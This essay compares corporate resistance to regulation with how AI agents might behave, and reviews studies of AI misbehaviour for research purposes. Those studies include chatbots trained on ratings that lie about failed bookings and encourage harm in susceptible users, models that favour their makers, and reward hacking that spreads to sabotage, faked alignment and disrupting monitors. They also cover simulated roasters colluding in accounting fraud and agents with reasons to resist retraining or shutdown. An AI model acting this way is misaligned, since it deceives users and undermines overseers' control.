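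### Restraint, rivalry or milder rules

AI companies sometimes support regulation. Anthropic has supported tougher rules and opposed preemption. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said that both large AI developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A company might support such rules because it thinks AI is dangerous, because the rules would hurt its rivals more, or because it expects something worse without them.

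Leading the Future's position on the RAISE Act fits the last explanation best. It fought Bores largely because he had wanted a stronger law than the one New York passed. Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. Leading the Future then supported it, much as the drinks company in the earlier example would back a mild law to avoid a costly tax. But someone who honestly thought the first draft was excessive would have taken the same position, so we can't tell from this record what the donors believed.

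Rivalry could explain some of Anthropic's support for regulation, since its competitors would have to follow the same rules, but the rules don't obviously favour it. The June draft placed the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Smaller competitors would have been exempt from those duties, whereas a market leader using regulation to keep out newcomers would want rules that burden smaller companies.

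Anthropic's support is not strong proof of restraint either, because these rules would add little to its burden. The large developers have already promised much of what the bills require, such as assessing the risks of their models. A much better test would be whether a company supports a rule that would delay its next product or take a profitable one off the market.

Trahan's change to the FRONTIER Act provides another test of why companies support audits. The June draft offered companies relief from state laws in exchange for audits. The new version keeps the audits but lets stricter state laws stand. Companies that accepted audits only to get preemption should lose interest in the bill, while those that wanted audits anyway should still support it. The test would work even for Public First, which is less opposed to preemption than its campaigns suggest. Its co-founder Brad Carson told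 CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law.

### Waiting for evidence

Some opponents of AI rules accept that regulation may be needed but say there isn't enough evidence for it yet. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding more evidence first can prevent it from being gathered, because AI companies control much of the information about their systems. Governments that wait for proof of harm before requiring companies to share that information may wait a very long time. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.

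The case for waiting to regulate AI is stronger than the comparison with tobacco suggests. Tobacco companies kept asking for proof long after scientists had it, whereas the most serious harms that people fear from AI have not happened. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there are no past cases to base an estimate on. A law based on a wrong guess could block useful products without making anyone safer. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, would wait until researchers know what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. He has a financial interest in light regulation, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss his position.

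Casper and colleagues answer by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what companies may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by making them keep records, report accidents or allow outside tests. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce evidence.

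An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system will cause $10 billion of damage, and restricting it would cost $2 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a government that has to choose now should leave the system alone. But suppose a $50 million audit would reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous. The government would then pay for the restriction only in the 10% of cases where it was needed. The expected total cost, including the audit, would fall from $1 billion to $250 million. Even an audit that missed half of the dangerous systems would reduce the total to $650 million.

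Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering the largest models, protecting whistleblowers and documenting how to shut a system down. They think the burden on companies would be small, since a badly drawn threshold would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork. That is probably too optimistic, because an auditor who sees a company's code could leak it, and a careless audit could reassure people about a dangerous system. A company that must hand over its risk assessments may also write less down. Casper and colleagues reply that lawyers already warn companies not to document dangers, and that a legal duty to keep records would counteract that pressure.

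Their argument also applies to preemption. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties in three areas, all of which produce evidence about AI systems. The bill would have required similar information nationally, so it might still have produced more evidence overall, but states could not have demanded anything the federal law left out.

Casper and colleagues show how similar the rhetoric can be by printing three statements that call for more evidence and inviting readers to guess which industry each concerned. One came from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024. The comparison has the same weakness as the lists of industry tactics, which is that people who are right to ask for more evidence use the same words as people who are stalling.

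Their more specific complaint is about disclosure in the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which called for strong evidence before governments commit to far-reaching rules. Five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, including Meta, but the article listed only their university positions. The authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name those affiliations. Readers should have been told about these ties, though the other twelve authors, who had no such ties, signed the same argument.

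### What businesses tell regulators

If AI businesses want policy to rest on evidence, they might be expected to supply plenty of it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) checked whether they do, using the comments that American agencies collect before making rules or issuing guidance. They started with 13,698 comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information, and analysed the 2,664 left after removing short and duplicate ones.

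Businesses included fewer citations in their comments than most other organizations did. Comments of the same length from civil society groups, universities, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses cited websites far more often than any other type of source.

Tran and colleagues found little support, at least in public comments, for the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check. Businesses did not cite their own work more often than other groups did. Thirty-eight organizations, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. But 64% of the research that businesses cited from their own work had not yet been peer-reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

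Tran and colleagues think the lack of citations conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. This criticism may be unfair to some companies, because the study's "business" category covers any firm that commented, from AI developers to firms that merely use AI, and the study didn't check whether the firms asking for more evidence were the ones that cited little. The number of citations is also a poor measure of a comment's usefulness, since a regulator could learn more from an engineer's account of how a system failed than from 20 footnotes.

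Companies can also leave the detailed arguments to trade associations, which cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did and government sources about twice as often. Companies have other ways to reach officials too, such as private meetings, where researchers can't count citations.

### How AI systems describe their makers

AI companies can also influence opinion in a way cigarette makers could not, because millions of people ask their products about the news. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether AI systems are lenient towards the companies that made them. The researchers gave 21 language models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. Using 25 prompts, they asked the models, for example, whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer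 was, without being told which model had written it.

Some companies' scandals are worse than others', so a simple average would have been misleading. Suppose a company's models score 3.5 out of 5 when they discuss its own scandals and 3.0 when they discuss other companies' scandals. If other companies' models score 3.1 and 3.0 on the same two sets of stories, then 0.1 of the 0.5-point difference comes from the stories themselves and the remaining 0.4 is favouritism.

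Finke and Casper put the result on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means a model is always entirely favourable about its maker and entirely unfavourable about other companies.

| Company | Favouritism |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | None detected |

The effects for the first four companies are very unlikely to be due to chance, but most are small, and a user would rarely notice them in a single conversation. One of the more extreme answers came from a DeepSeek model given a news story in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data. Asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, the model answered no and noted that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own use of data. That answer may be reasonable, and the favouritism shows up only when it is compared with how models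 treat other companies.

The bias in these results is probably not just an extension of the companies' lobbying. Anthropic has asked for stricter rules, yet its models slightly favoured the company. Meta has paid to fight state regulation, but its models showed no detectable favouritism.

Finke and Casper can't say what causes it. A company might train its models to protect its reputation on purpose, or it might do so by accident, for instance by training them on documents its employees wrote. Finke and Casper also suggest that a model could develop the goal of protecting its maker without anyone intending it. In its published guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on political subjects but also to be careful not to cause the company reputational harm. These instructions could conflict when someone asks about an Anthropic scandal.

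At the four companies whose models showed bias, the newest models showed the least. Developers may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognizing a test. At least 23 answers from two of Anthropic's models mentioned a possible test, usually in response to stories too recent for their training data. Experimenters could look for the cause of the bias by telling a model that a rival company had made it. If the model then favored the rival, the bias would depend on which company the model identified as its maker. If it still favored its real maker, the training data would be a more likely explanation.

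## Experiments on AI systems rewarded for human approval

Finke and Casper measured how much a chatbot favoured its maker, but they couldn't find the cause because they tested finished products. Researchers who train a model themselves know what they rewarded and can compare its behaviour before and after training.

### Training on thumbs-up ratings

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These ratings cost a company nothing, and training on them may please users and keep them using the product. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what else such training might do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. Each round of training made the model more likely to give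 the kinds of answers that earned a thumbs-up.

The simulated users wanted a booking, a view on politics, help with a personal problem, or advice about trying something harmful. When a booking failed, they could not see the error, and they tended to give the chatbot a bad rating if it admitted the failure. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to encourage violence and drug use in users who wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views.

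Williams and colleagues had designed these users to reward bad answers, so this result mainly shows how quickly new training can override earlier safety training. They then had only 2% of the users with personal problems reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

For example, suppose two users in 100 reward encouragement and the other 98 reward sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets two. To get all 100, the model has to tell the two groups apart, so training keeps pushing it to distinguish them. In the experiment, the descriptions of susceptible users hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without this hint.

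Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. A tester who tried the chatbot on 50 randomly chosen users would have more than a one-in-three chance of picking none of the susceptible 2%. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than before.

When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so we can't tell from these justifications whether the model meant well.

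The users were simulated, partly because of the cost and ethical problems of using real people. Williams and colleagues say the feedback isn't representative, and they call the setting about trying something harmful unrealistic because users who followed the bad advice then had a good experience. The experiment therefore shows what training can produce if a few users give such feedback, but it doesn't measure how many real users do. Google's Gemma 2 models gave similar results, but all the models in these tests are small and old by today's standards.

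### Competing for customers, voters and readers

A company that sells through a chatbot has to please its users and also do better than its competitors. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win this kind of competition. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people each chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write the winning version. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version, and models trained this way won slightly more often on average.

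The table shows the results of that second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for deception, and human checkers agreed with it on 88 of 100 examples.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
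| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from the 78 reported in the news article to 80. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements, though populism is not necessarily dishonest. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became more common but stayed below 2%.

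The paper's best-known numbers make the trade-off look neater than it was. Its summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised deception by only 5.7%, from 2.3% to 2.4% of pitches, which is less than the variation between repeated checks. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The largest figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, does come from the same model and training method as the gain it is paired with. The number of posts containing disinformation rose from 17 to about 49 in 1,024.

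Deception can't explain most of Llama's success in sales either. Only 2.6% of its pitches were deceptive after training. Even if those pitches had won every contest and the rest had won half, the win rate would have been 51.3%, not 55.9%. Most of the improvement must have come from better writing or honest persuasion, with a little extra deception as a by-product.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The models won at least as often on average, and misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections rose again. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Training a model to win therefore doesn't always make it more deceptive, and the outcome depends partly on what the audience rewards.

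Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They said only which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and nobody tested whether they would have spotted the false claims. A real customer can return a product that isn't as described, so a company that trained on returns as well as sales might get a more honest model.

### From the audience to the overseer

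A model that learns to please its users might also learn to interfere with the people and programs that supervise it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this with a series of training tasks that led from flattery towards tampering with the model's own reward. Williams and colleagues point out that the tampering was very rare, even with a carefully designed series of tasks.

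Later experiments began with reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a coding model might pass automatic tests without solving the problem. The reward in these experiments came from tests rather than human approval, but they are still relevant to whether cheating spreads.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved on unrelated tests. The models sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable. The last may work because a model that has permission to cheat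 doesn't learn to break rules in general.

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training, so three researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They used programming problems with three built-in shortcuts. They described the shortcuts in the instructions to some models and told those models not to use them. They first trained other models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about the shortcuts.

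Most of the models learned to cheat, but wider misconduct was inconsistent. After training on the documents, two versions of the open model Olmo had overall misconduct scores of 6% to 13%. Much of that came from a single test of whether a model would frame a colleague, which one run failed 65% of the time. The same Olmo runs failed 4% to 15% of the time on another test, which checks whether a model will disrupt the system that monitors it. These failures are the closest any of the training experiments came to a system acting against its restraints.

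*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found almost no wider misconduct in models that had learned to cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many coding tasks with different weaknesses. The models learned to cheat often, including on some unfamiliar tasks, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet they scored close to zero for misconduct on the tests from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted its monitor, as it had before training. Even telling a model that cheating was a sign of a "broken, misaligned model", and then rewarding it for cheating, did not make it misbehave more widely.

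| Study | How models learned of the shortcuts | Training tasks | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents or instructions | Anthropic's own coding tasks | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Documents, instructions or both | Programming problems with three shortcuts | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Trial and error | Varied coding tasks with many shortcuts | Almost none |

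The documents may explain part of the difference. A model trained on thousands of articles about reward hacking may learn it as a character trait and pick up other traits that go with it. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone raised misconduct in two of their four models, before any reward for cheating, although Anthropic had found no such effect. The smaller Olmo model also scored at least 10% after training on documents, compared with about 4% when its instructions mentioned the shortcuts. But the larger Olmo scored about 6% either way, so the documents can't explain all of the difference.

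Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that varied tasks may teach a model a set of tricks instead of a general habit of cheating. They also admit they may not have trained their models long enough. The choice of model probably isn't the main reason, because both of their models did become broadly misaligned when trained directly on examples of bad conduct. To settle this, someone would need to train one model on one set of tasks and vary only the documents.

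### Language models in charge of companies

Some researchers have skipped the training and told a model to run a business. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coffee trade with two farms, two roasters and two shops, each run by a language model. The models could offer goods for sale, bid for them, pay bills and send each other messages. The researchers tested eight models as one of the roasters and told each to maximize net income over 90 days. They saw no misconduct, and none of the eight sent a message to the other roaster.

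The researchers then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days, which no model had reached without a target. They told each roaster that it would lose its role if it missed the target, that profit was irrelevant, and that the method was "fully your decision". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ran one roaster, took part in a form of accounting fraud in which two firms sell each other goods at inflated prices so that both can record the revenue.

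Whether the fraud went ahead depended on which model ran the rival roaster. Kimi K3.1 Pro and another copy of Astra each took part in all three runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash took part in two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time. Three runs are too few to establish that a model is honest, since a model that accepted half the time would still refuse all three about one time in eight.

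When Astra ran both roasters, adding one sentence to its instructions stopped these trades. The sentence either warned that an outside auditor would report abnormal prices or prohibited sales without economic substance as fraud. KPMG's audit firm in Japan helped produce the study and has an interest in finding that audits work, but the prohibition worked just as well as the warning. The roasters then sold real coffee below cost, and average revenue at one of them fell from about $34,500 to $17,300. Astra missed its target instead of disobeying. The original instructions therefore explain much of the fraud, because they made revenue the only goal and prohibited nothing.

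In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a legal system to their simulation. The researchers told one model to run a company in an isolated town and maximize its profit and capital. Other models played three workers, a judge and a legislature that could write new laws after reviewing lawsuits. The characters described their actions in their own words, and another model decided what happened. Each simulation lasted four months, and the researchers ran each version six times.

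With no laws in force, the company cut wages and spending on safety. It also tried to split the workers by offering some better terms. In seven of eight attempts, fewer than two workers kept protesting. When the legislature banned one practice, the company turned to another that was still legal. In a version with a minimum wage of 30 an hour, it might pay 29.5 and restore the legal wage only after workers sued.

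This looks like the conduct of real employers, and the model may have been imitating them. Language models learn from a great deal of writing about greedy companies, and this one was playing a company with a single goal. Wang and colleagues never tried the same company with different instructions, such as to earn a profit while respecting the purpose of the law, so we can't tell how much of its behaviour came from the instructions. The CoffeeBench results suggest that even one sentence of instruction could have made a big difference.

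### Fixing one flaw and exposing another

Williams and colleagues tried to repair the training that had made their chatbot manipulative. They first mixed in examples of safe behaviour, which at one point made up three-quarters of the training data. The model gave almost as much harmful advice as before but did better on standard safety tests, so the remedy could have given a developer false confidence.

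The researchers then had another model remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings. But the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

Suppose an AI system handling 100 conversations about a failed booking would get 20 thumbs-up if it were honest, 50 if it changed the subject and 80 if it lied. If a filter removed every lie, changing the subject would then be rewarded most. To make honesty the most rewarded choice, the developer would have to change how users rate honesty or also catch every dishonest alternative.

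Sugiura and colleagues saw a similar shift in 2026 after they changed their simulation's accounting rules. When the roasters' target was profit instead of revenue, inflated trades still increased profit, because each firm could keep the goods it had bought on its books at the inflated price. The researchers then revalued all goods at market prices at the end of each run. Two copies of Astra had made inflated trades in all three runs before the change, but after the change they did so in only one. However, they also began to influence the market price itself, by holding back sales to shops and trading with each other at the highest price the new rule allowed.

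The correction still did some good, because the new scheme had to stay within a price limit. A tax that moves drinkers from spirits to beer may also be worth having. But a developer who checks only whether the original problem is gone will overestimate how much a fix has achieved.

### Gaming a measure and changing a rule

None of the training experiments gave a model a way to change a law. The chatbots could influence only the users who rated them. El and Zou's models wrote campaign statements, but no candidate took office and no legislature voted. The coding models could cheat on tests and, in separate scenarios, disrupt a monitor, but they could not persuade anyone to abolish the tests. The coffee roasters had accounting rules but no regulator to lobby.

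Cheating on a measure can still do serious harm outside a simulation. OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked. The break-in was not, however, an attempt to change the rules for AI.

Only *Law in Silico* included a rule-maker that the company could influence. The company could file lawsuits, which the legislature considered when it revised the law. In one version, the researchers introduced corruption by giving every ruling or law that favoured the workers a 70% chance of being overturned in the company's favour. The company then filed an average of 4.3 lawsuits per run, up from 0.8, while the workers filed about half as many as before.

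The company did not have to win its influence over the legal system, because the researchers built it into the simulation. Wang and colleagues still write that the company exploited workers "by influencing legislators and judges". The lawsuits show that the company made more use of a legal system that favoured it, but not that it sued to change the law, since winning a case was reason enough to sue.

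None of the experiments in this section gives a model trained on a score a legislature it can influence. A researcher could test this by having a model run a simulated company, with a budget to spend on its product, on obeying the law or on arguments to lawmakers. A proposed law would reduce the company's score in half the runs and leave it unchanged in the rest. The model would have an instrumental control incentive to influence the law only in the runs where the law reduced its score. If it opposed the law equally often in both halves, it would probably be imitating how companies behave rather than pursuing its score. Running the test before and after training, with the same instructions, would show whether the training had taught the model to lobby.

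## How far companies are a guide to AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as sending messages or running programs. Researchers have hardly tested AI systems on lobbying, so people who expect agents to resist regulation often base their argument on how companies behave. The argument has five steps.

1. Companies pursue a narrow measure, profit.
2. Many of them learned to act against the research, taxes and laws that reduced it.
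3. They did this because they were pursuing the measure.
4. AI agents also pursue measures, such as user ratings or test scores.
5. AI agents will therefore learn to act against whatever lowers their scores.

The first step is roughly true, and the tobacco documents are strong evidence for the second, at least in one industry. The third is harder to defend. Cigarette companies employed people who already understood legislatures and newspapers, and a desire for profit would have achieved little without them. The fourth step is ambiguous, because a system trained on a score doesn't necessarily pursue that score, just as a child rewarded with sweets for tidying may become a tidy adult who doesn't care about sweets.

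### Russell's profit machine

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks companies and AI systems can go wrong in the same way. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he calls a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. His example of a machine going wrong is a social media algorithm, like the recommender described earlier, that can get more clicks by changing its users. He thinks people with extreme political views click more predictably. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he warns that a capable machine with a fixed objective may act in advance to stop anyone from interfering with it.

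The NZ Herald quotes Russell applying this to the fossil fuel industry. He says society gave the industry the goal of maximizing profit, and it "has outwitted the rest of the human race". But the industry is made up of many firms whose interests sometimes conflict. For example, some producers of dirty coal welcomed the 1977 scrubber rule, which benefited them at the expense of producers of cleaner coal.

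Russell also thinks it is silly to blame companies for maximizing profit, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules", according to *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary of his BBC talks. He is only partly right, because companies helped write many of the rules, as the beverage industry did in California. This makes the comparison with AI agents more worrying, because it is much harder to correct an optimizer by rewriting its rules if it can change them too.

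Russell defines an agent broadly, as anything that perceives and acts, which includes corporations, nations and thermostats. A thermostat has a fixed objective but does not try to weaken rules. To do that, an agent also needs some way to influence the rule and a reason to use it.

### Chiang and Alexander on projection

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang uses the resemblance between companies and AI to dismiss the fear of AI. His essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this believable because their own companies pursue growth in the same way. The imaginary AI lacks what he calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a plan is a good idea. The people who run companies have this ability,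 but he thinks markets discourage them from using it, which is why governments have to regulate companies. He concludes that the fear is probably sincere but fits capitalism better than AI.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* that the likeness between companies and AI supports the fear of AI. Facebook's employees know that people value friendships away from a screen, but the company has no incentive to act on this. A future AI could likewise understand what people value and not act on it. Alexander compares Chiang's reasoning to arguing that fusion power plants will never exist because they resemble stars. He also says that the fear began with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, not in Silicon Valley, and that technology executives took it up later.

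Alexander is right that the psychology of people who fear something doesn't show whether their fear is justified. But his reply doesn't establish that AI systems will behave like companies. That depends on how developers train the systems and what they allow them to do. Chiang's concern about companies also remains valid even if he is wrong about AI.

### Grace's objection

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts tests the argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Companies pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do things that no individual can. If the argument were sound, companies should be about to take control of the future from everyone else. They do cause real problems, but people mostly keep those problems under control, so she thinks the argument proves too much.

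Grace anticipates the reply that companies are safer because they consist of people, aren't clever enough or don't pursue their goals consistently. Any of these might be true, she says, but then the case for AI catastrophe has to explain why the same thing won't protect us from AI. She still considers catastrophe a reasonable concern, though far from certain. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that existing work answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them.

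Another reply, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, says Grace chose the wrong organizations, because the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company. A comparison with governments is less comforting, since they have fought wars that killed millions. It also suggests that companies may be manageable partly because something stronger can restrain them.

Grace's objection is much weaker against the claim that AI agents might weaken particular rules. A company can delay a law without controlling the future, as Scotland's whisky producers did for years. Societies can survive such conduct and still suffer serious harm from it.

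### Where companies fall short

Yudkowsky compares companies with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Companies do best at work they can divide among many people. Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could not have played the board game Go much better than its strongest player. Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, and that companies are often worse at strategy than their chief executives.

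Some lobbying work can be divided among many people, and some depends on a good idea. A trade association can split the job of contacting 100 legislators among 20 people, but threatening California with a worse initiative took one good idea. Companies that lack ideas can copy each other, as the AI industry did with the crypto industry's election campaign. A superintelligence might find strategies that no lobbyist has thought of, but today's agents may not, so how good a guide companies are depends on the kind of AI.

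Yudkowsky also lists advantages that a superintelligence would have, such as thinking faster, having copies that cooperate and being able to improve its own algorithms. He doesn't mention that humans can inspect and retrain an AI, which is one of the main reasons an agent might be safer than a company.

| Difference | Company | AI agent | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscience | Some employees refuse or leak | Copies share the same training | Higher if the training is bad |
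| Visibility | Meetings may leave no record | Operators can log every action | Lower if outsiders can see the logs |
| Legal liability | Managers fear personal penalties | The agent has no freedom or savings to lose | Higher |
| Rivals | Firms often want different laws | Copies may share one goal | Higher |
| Speed | Campaigns take weeks or months | Some work takes minutes | Higher |
| Copying | New staff need hiring and training | More computers can run more copies | Higher |
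| Inspection and retraining | Outsiders usually need a court order | Developers can test and alter the system | Lower |

### Conscience, records and the law

A company that hides something has to trust its staff not to reveal it. Suppose 50 employees know about a hidden study, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is 64%. If AI agents did most of the work and only five employees knew, the chance would fall to about 10%. Real employees influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative. Employees can also take a long time to act on their consciences. About 40 years passed between the tobacco companies' meeting at the Plaza Hotel and the leak of Brown and Williamson's files.

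An AI agent can refuse too, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it had a chance to commit fraud in the simulated coffee trade. If a model refuses reliably, every copy of it probably will, which no employer could expect of a thousand people. But if the model is willing, there may be no copy that objects and warns someone.

An agent's work could be easier to check afterwards than a company's. Nobody has a record of what beverage representatives said to California's governor at dinner in 2018, but an operator (the person or company that puts an agent to work) can save every message the agent sends. Those logs protect the public only if someone other than the operator can read them.

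Legal liability restrains companies partly because managers have interests of their own. Yudkowsky points out that an executive may reject a profitable but illegal plan for fear of prosecution. If a company had a rival's chief executive killed, the people who took the greatest legal risks wouldn't receive all the benefits. An AI agent has no such personal interests. Courts can still punish its operator or developer, but they may have trouble proving that anyone intended what the agent did.

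### Rivals, copies and speed

Firms' separate interests can make it hard for them to cooperate. In the earlier example of ten drinks companies sharing the cost of a campaign, each could gain by letting the others pay. Suppose instead that ten copies of an AI agent run the campaign and all care about the combined result. A copy that dropped out would save its $700,000 share but cost the group $3.6 million, so none would have a reason to drop out. Copies that care only about their own separate results would have the same problem as the firms.

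Agents from competing developers might also report each other or support different rules. But competition between models didn't prevent collusion in the coffee simulation, where Astra and Kimi took part in the fraud together.

Speed helps with some parts of a campaign more than others. An agent that could write a public comment every minute could produce 1,440 in a day, but a legislature would still need time to debate and vote. Companies are already fast enough to surprise their opponents, and Michigan's ban on local soda taxes took only 36 days from proposal to law. An agent's speed may be more dangerous when the restraint is itself software, such as a program that monitors the agent, because the agent could interfere with it before a person noticed.

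### Inspection and the off switch

A developer can run an AI agent many times with and without a rule that lowers its score, which nobody can do with a tobacco company. The developer can also retrain an agent that misbehaves, whereas a court can fine a company but can't directly change its managers' motives.

Testing and retraining have limits. Models sometimes recognize when they are being tested. After retraining, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips instead. An agent that expects retraining might also have a reason to prevent it, if the new training would stop the agent from achieving its current goal.

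Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine gives an action an 80% chance of being worth ten points to people and a 20% chance of being worth minus 20. If it acts unchecked, the expected value is four points. If someone who knows the right answer can switch it off first, the bad outcome never happens and the expected value rises to eight. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason depends on the person's judgement. If they also stopped more than half of the good actions, the machine would do better to ignore them.

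A drinks company has no comparable reason to welcome restraint. It knows that it wants profit, so a tax can't teach it anything about its goal. An AI agent built to Russell's design would be uncertain about its goal, and could learn about it from people's attempts to restrain it. That is a reason to design agents this way, but it doesn't show that existing ones are safe, because in 2022 Russell described almost all AI systems as built to pursue fixed objectives.

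### The operator's aim and the agent's

An AI agent might weaken a rule because its operator wants it to, or because its own training favours doing so. People arguing about companies and AI often treat these two cases as the same.

Suppose a drinks company tells an agent to defeat a soda tax. The agent looks for sympathetic scientists, drafts a bill and writes to legislators. It is pursuing the company's aim by doing work that lobbyists and public relations firms used to do. The evidence about companies applies directly, because the company's incentive hasn't changed.

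Using AI agents does change the cost of a campaign. In the earlier example, a campaign that saved the company $36 million wasn't worth running at $40 million. If agents halved the price to $20 million, the company would gain $16 million by running it. Health groups could use agents too, but each of their supporters would still gain very little by contributing.

AI companies are also operators, and they already run their own political campaigns. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* argues that developers will become harder to rein in as their systems become more valuable, and compares unplugging a powerful AI to unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. This fits the theory that a company will spend more to stop a rule when it has more to lose. Chiang has since said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it, according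 to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. On this reading, his argument is about operators, and the record of companies supports that argument much better than it supports his dismissal of AI risk.

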